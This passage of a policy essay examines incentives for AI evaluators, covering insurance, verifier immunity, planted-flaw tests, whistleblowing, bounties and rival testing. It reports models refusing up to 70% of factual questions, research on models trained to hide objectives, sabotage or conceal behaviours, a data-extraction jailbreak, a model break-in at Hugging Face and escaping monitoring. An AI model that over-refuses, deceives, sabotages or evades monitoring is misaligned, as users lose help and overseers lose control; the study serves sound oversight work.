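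These plans would compensate more victims, but they would also reduce the insurer's reason to search for the worst flaws. In the $100 billion example, federal reinsurance above $500 million would not change the insurer's decision about testing. A fee based on computing power is hard to cheat, but a developer would pay the same whether or not it had looked for flaws. The government could make good testing a condition of its support, but it would then itself have to judge the testing.

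Investors could carry some of the risk through catastrophe bonds. They would earn interest in normal years and lose their money after a disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes charging riskier developers more, based on an independent safety index that it compares to credit ratings. The index could have the same weakness as credit ratings, because the price of the bonds would depend on it and developers would want whoever compiled it to be generous. Investors would have a strong interest in an accurate index, but many buyers of mortgage-backed securities also had a strong interest in accurate ratings, and many of those securities were still rated too highly.

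### Immunity for verification organisations

The leading federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would move in the opposite direction. Like the earlier discussion draft, it would allow lawsuits against a licensed IVO over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct. Claims over death or serious physical injury would require clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules would not be liable. People who lost only property could not sue, although the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) counts $1 billion of property damage as a catastrophe.

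Fathom, which supports the bill, has praised the idea of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". IVOs would be accountable to the Department of Commerce, which would license them and could order another assessment to check their findings. They would have very limited accountability to victims.

Immunity could undo other reforms. In the earlier example of an examiner with no business to lose, $20,000 of extra work returned $25,000, entirely because of a 5% chance of a $10 million penalty. If that penalty were court damages, immunity would reduce the return to zero.

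Some protection is reasonable because evaluators are small. A single billion-dollar claim would bankrupt any of them, so few would accept the work without it. A cap on damages would keep some of the deterrent. If Congress limited damages to ten times the fee, an evaluator that charged $1 million could still owe $10 million. The bill may change, since LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it still before House committees at the last recorded action, in July.

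### Hiding known flaws in the product

Fines and lawsuits depend on somebody discovering a missed problem, which may take years or never happen. A planted flaw is a defect that someone inserts deliberately, so that person will know at once whether the examiner found it.

Some forensic laboratories test their analysts with samples disguised as evidence from ordinary cases. In one of these blind tests, the laboratory's quality staff might submit blood with a known alcohol level. The analyst's report then shows how well the laboratory does its everyday work. In an open proficiency test, the analyst knows the sample is a test and may take special care. Blind tests take some effort to prepare because the packaging and paperwork have to look genuine.

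Planted flaws can make a modest penalty effective. In the original example, $20,000 of extra effort had an expected return of −$75,000. Suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that the product contains a planted flaw. The examiner loses $2 million for missing it, and no client will object if the examiner reports it. The same effort raises the chance of finding it by 50 percentage points, which is worth $100,000 on average. The total expected return is then $25,000, so the effort is worthwhile. This works only if the examiner can't tell planted flaws from real ones.

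In 2025, Anthropic tried a version of this with AI. Researchers trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, and teams of other researchers tried to work out what the objective was. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains why it is hard to turn this exercise into a reliable score for human examiners. Each team can do the exercise only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Teams also differ in skill, and there are too few experts to form enough teams.

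Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the same game repeatedly. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar game.

### How many planted flaws are enough?

A few planted flaws are not enough to show whether an examiner is good. Suppose a good examiner finds 80% of serious flaws and a weak one finds 50%, and an authority plants several equally difficult flaws and sets a pass mark.

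| Planted flaws | Pass mark | Chance that the weak examiner passes | Chance that the good examiner fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 26% |
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 12% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 9% |
| 28 | 19 | 4% | 4% |

With five flaws, the good examiner fails the test about a quarter of the time. The authority needs 28 flaws to keep the chances of failing a good examiner and of passing a poor one both below 5%. It would take about 200 flaws to distinguish, with the same reliability, an examiner who catches 80% of them from one who catches 70%.

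Human evaluators would struggle to reach these numbers. METR spent ten business days testing Mythos 5.1. At that pace, testing 28 models would take 280 business days, or more than a year. An authority could hide several flaws in one model or spread them over several years, though the examiner's staff and methods might change over that time.

Anthropic has tested its pre-release audit on a small scale. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless models. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to identify the saboteurs, using about 2,100 transcripts per model from an automated tester, and classified all five models correctly. The automated tester's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its transcripts contained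 clear evidence against the other two, but this got lost among thousands of others.

This is encouraging, but an examiner who finds only half of such flaws would catch all three one time in eight. Treutlein and colleagues also made the test fairly easy, since the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. And the researcher knew he was looking for saboteurs, so this was closer to an open proficiency test than a blind one.

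Without the harmless models, an examiner could get a perfect score by calling every model a saboteur. The harmless models also misbehaved more than the models Anthropic sells, so an examiner who compared them with a normal product might have noticed the tampering rather than the flaw.

An examiner's score can depend as much on the choice of flaw as on the examiner's skill. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to confess, then had an AI agent investigate them. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and in 58% with the best tool.

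With that tool, the agent succeeded 87% of the time on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but it did much worse on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. An examiner's score could therefore depend heavily on the method used to plant the flaws. The agent could also make ten guesses per model and succeed if any was right, which is more generous than a real audit. The 56 models contain only 14 different behaviours, so they give less information about an examiner's performance than 56 unrelated flaws would.

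To test an outside evaluator blind, the developer would have to build a flawed model and present it as the real one. The developer could plant easy flaws to make its favourite evaluator look good, so a public authority or a second evaluator should choose the flaws. The developer would also need strict controls to make sure it never released the flawed model.

Someone also has to act on the scores. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, and want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for published assessments of audit quality. Planted flaws would give such a body evidence about rare dangers before a disaster occurred. Insurers could also use the scores to decide whose tests to rely on when setting premiums.

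## Giving other people a reason to find problems

People other than official examiners can also find flaws. An employee may notice one while doing other work, and a journalist or a rival company may go looking for one. An examiner's reluctance to find problems matters less if some of these people gain from finding them.

### Who reveals corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales investigated who first exposed frauds at large US companies. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. Law firms sue almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so these lawsuits probably include nearly every big fraud that came to light, along with many weak claims.

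The researchers kept only US companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501 suits. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and suits about wrongdoing by outsiders such as underwriters, which left 230. They also removed 14 suits in which the company probably could not have known that its optimistic statements would prove wrong, for a final sample of 216. These are alleged frauds, because the companies settled and almost never admitted wrongdoing.

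For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to work out who had exposed the problem. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press usually calls the whistleblower. The company itself revealed the problem in 64 cases, often after a change of managers or a financial crisis, and someone else revealed it in the other 152.

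| Who revealed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes catching fraud, revealed fewer than one in five of these cases. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24% and the auditors' fell to 7%. Auditors may do better than these figures suggest, because the figures leave out cases where an auditor made a client correct its accounts early enough to avoid a scandal.

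Half of the auditors who spoke up lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light some other way. Those who spoke up also did not attract significantly more new clients. Journalists did better. Within a year, 18% of the 17 journalists who exposed a fraud had been promoted and none had been demoted, compared with 10% promoted and 12% demoted among 154 colleagues in similar jobs.

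### Rewards for employees

Employees revealed more frauds than any other group, even though speaking up usually harmed their careers. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. More than a third of the employees who revealed frauds stayed anonymous.

Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Two employees in the sample received $35 million each, and a third received $70 million. Such rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries.

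Other ways to earn money from such information are hard to find. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to bet against its shares until he realised that this was insider trading. He then offered his information to a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government, and earned only a small consulting contract.

Rewards could also encourage false accusations, but a smaller share of lawsuits was frivolous in healthcare than in other industries. Dyck and colleagues checked whether employees speak up more in regulated industries or in companies with fewer layers of management, and neither explained the difference. The main weakness is the small sample. The percentages imply about 17 healthcare frauds, of which employees revealed seven.

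Legal protection seems to have done less than money to bring employees forward. In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened protection against dismissal for employees who report fraud at listed companies. The employees' share of cases then fell from 18% to 13%, while the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%. The same law restricted auditors' consulting work and gave independent directors, not managers, the power to hire auditors. Because the shares add up to 100%, the employees' share could have fallen just because auditors caught more, but there is no sign that protection alone brought many more employees forward.

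### How much fraud nobody finds

A study of revealed frauds leaves out the ones that stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the number of hidden frauds from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed companies. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, and journalists and short sellers also examined these companies closely.

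Suppose this extra scrutiny exposed older frauds at 6% of Andersen's former clients, while normal scrutiny exposed them at 2% of other companies. If the two groups had been equally honest, normal scrutiny would catch at most a third of frauds. It would catch a smaller share if the extra scrutiny also missed some. If the extra scrutiny caught only 80%, for example, normal scrutiny would catch about 27%.

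The researchers' best estimate of the normal rate was one third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They concluded that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The method would overestimate hidden fraud if Andersen's clients had been worse than average, though earlier studies had found no such difference. A new team could apply the same idea to AI by re-examining every model that one evaluator had passed.

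### What AI companies' employees risk

A developer's employees can see its training records, its internal incidents and models that nobody outside the company has used, but they can lose a great deal by speaking out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024. OpenAI backed down after the press reported it.

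US law protects AI employees unevenly. Most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and a model may be dangerous without anyone breaking the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some warnings about risks that involve no illegal conduct, but only where the possible harm exceeds 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed which employees it covers.

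New York's law is broader. The state's attorney general has also invited AI workers to report dangers through a secure website, anonymously if they prefer (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). The European Union scheduled protection to begin in August 2026 for people who report breaches of its AI Act.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in Congress, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if it was not illegal. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

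The bill's protection might still not be enough if employees at AI companies respond as those in the fraud study seem to have. A reward modelled on the False Claims Act would also be too small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, so a 30% share of one fine would be at most $300,000. Even with that reward, an employee with $2 million in shares and a 50% chance of losing them would expect to lose $700,000. A useful reward would have to depend on how serious the danger was rather than on the size of the fine.

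Some employees speak out anyway. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful to control. New York City's council speaker then asked him to testify, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026).

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

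OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", it said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not describe the violations or connect them with METR.

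The researchers gave their own accounts in social media posts and in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni):

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its rules while the investigation went on.
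- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that senior people supported this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do, and that she reported herself within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

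All three deny leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newest models were to monitor.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish, and people who have lost their jobs tend to describe their conduct favourably. But the effect on their former colleagues depends less on who is right than on whether those colleagues know what is forbidden. Employees who don't know which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired will probably say less. The researchers asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would take little effort and would help even if the dismissals were justified.

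They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That did not happen, since METR was one of the four evaluators OpenAI named in November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives have asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers.

Whistleblower law might not have helped Korbak even if his account is correct. SB 53 protects reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, so it probably doesn't cover the conversations with private evaluators that embedded evaluation depends on.

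### Outside researchers

Independent researchers can test any model they can buy access to, and a striking discovery can advance their careers. In 2023, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word endlessly could make it reproduce parts of its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

Researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued because developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards. Since 2022, US prosecutors have had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. In 2024, the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI safety research from a ban on bypassing digital locks. It thought the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms.

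In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. The first is not to sue researchers who follow set rules, such as reporting a flaw privately before making it public. The second is not to close these researchers' accounts, with independent review of any dispute. Without the second promise, a developer could still stop an unwelcome study by closing the researcher's account. The main difficulty is deciding who counts as a genuine researcher, since a criminal who wants help with a weapon may type the same questions. Universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for people in advance, though this would leave out some talented amateurs.

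*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a centre that would pass each report to every developer it might affect. A trick that works on one model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one company may leave the rest exposed. Shared reports would also make later misses easier to trace, because an evaluator who missed a reported flaw could not claim that nobody knew about it.

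### Tests by rival developers

A model developer's rivals have the skill to test its models and would benefit if its customers left. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own Claude models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a factual accuracy test. Refusing avoided many wrong answers but made the models less useful.

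Rivals can choose tests that favor their own models, and each company had probably already trained its models with its own tests in mind. Anthropic still concluded that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as the Claude models, and a company that only wanted to embarrass its competitor would not have published that. Reports of individual failures are more trustworthy than comparisons between models, because the other developer can rerun a test that its model failed.

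Rivals may also be too lenient. If each expects the other to test its next model, both may prefer to avoid a damaging report. A frightening discovery could also bring new rules or drive customers away from the whole industry, so rivals can share an interest in a clean result. Regular exchanges in which a third party picks the tests would reduce both problems, but testers would still depend on the company under test for access. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, although it said it would still allow safety testing.

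### Journalists, investors and short sellers

Journalists gain most from big stories about famous companies, so they have a reason to look for problems at AI developers. In a September 2026 letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) relied partly on press reports to say that the company might have limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face break-in. But journalists can seldom test a model's dangerous abilities themselves, so they need sources, and frightened employees make poor ones. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is largely true of the technical evidence, but slightly overstated in general, since reporters do obtain leaks.

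The role of investors is more speculative. Google's parent company and Meta are already publicly traded, and other AI developers may follow. Shareholders revealed only 3% of the frauds in Dyck and colleagues' study, and people who own AI shares would usually rather hear good news. Short sellers, however, benefit from bad news, because they borrow shares, sell them, and make a profit if they can buy them back for less.

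Short selling would probably give people a reason to find some flaws but not others. The share prices of the companies in the fraud study fell by 20% on average when the fraud came to light, so a $10 million bet against them would have earned about $2 million. If an AI flaw reduced the developer's value by only 0.5%, the same bet would earn $50,000, which might not pay for the investigation. Short sellers would look for false claims about revenue or reliability before biological dangers, which would harm people outside the company. They would also have a reason to exaggerate, so outsiders would need to be able to repeat their tests.

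### How to set a bounty

In the effort model, a bounty increases *R*, the reward for finding a flaw. Anyone who meets the conditions can try to claim it. Bova's warning about bounties applies to auditors who depend on them for income. An open bounty can avoid that problem if the official evaluator still receives a normal fee.

A bounty should define what counts as a find clearly enough that other people can check it. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could use a single prompt to get a model past its safeguards on ten questions about biology and chemistry. Anyone with access to the model could check a claim by running the prompt. An offer to pay for "misaligned behaviour" would lead to arguments about what qualifies. The rules should name the version of the model, say how often the failure must occur, and set larger prizes for more serious flaws.

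**How much to pay.** Suppose a search takes 100 hours and a researcher values her time at $100 an hour. A $25,000 prize is worth pursuing if she has more than a 40% chance of winning it. If 20 equally skilled people compete for a single prize, her chance is at most 5%, and the prize would have to exceed $200,000. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge in which 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking its safeguards. The challenge paid out $55,000, or about $15 an hour. Many people evidently took part for fun or prestige, but a developer can't count on that for long or tedious searches.

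A developer that judges claims against its own model has a reason to call a serious flaw minor. It could instead pay the prize money to a third party in advance, let independent experts judge the claims, and have any unclaimed money added to the next prize. It would then save nothing if a claim were rejected. Finders also need a right to publish after a fixed delay, since otherwise a developer can use the bounty to buy their silence. OpenAI's 2025 bounty required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement.

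Bounties attract false alarms. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many of them written by AI. If checking a report costs $200 and only one in 20 is real, each real find costs $4,000 to identify, which is trivial for a large AI developer but not for volunteers. A small deposit, refunded for any honest report, would discourage people from submitting hundreds of guesses. The organiser could also require each report to include a script that reproduces the failure.

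A bounty also can't reveal much about models that developers use only internally. In the fraud study, inside information made people more likely to expose a fraud, although this advantage disappeared when the largest cases received more weight. A developer could offer its own staff prizes for showing that an internal model had escaped monitoring. It would have to exclude the people who built the monitoring system, because they could otherwise leave a gap in it and share the prize with whoever reported the gap.
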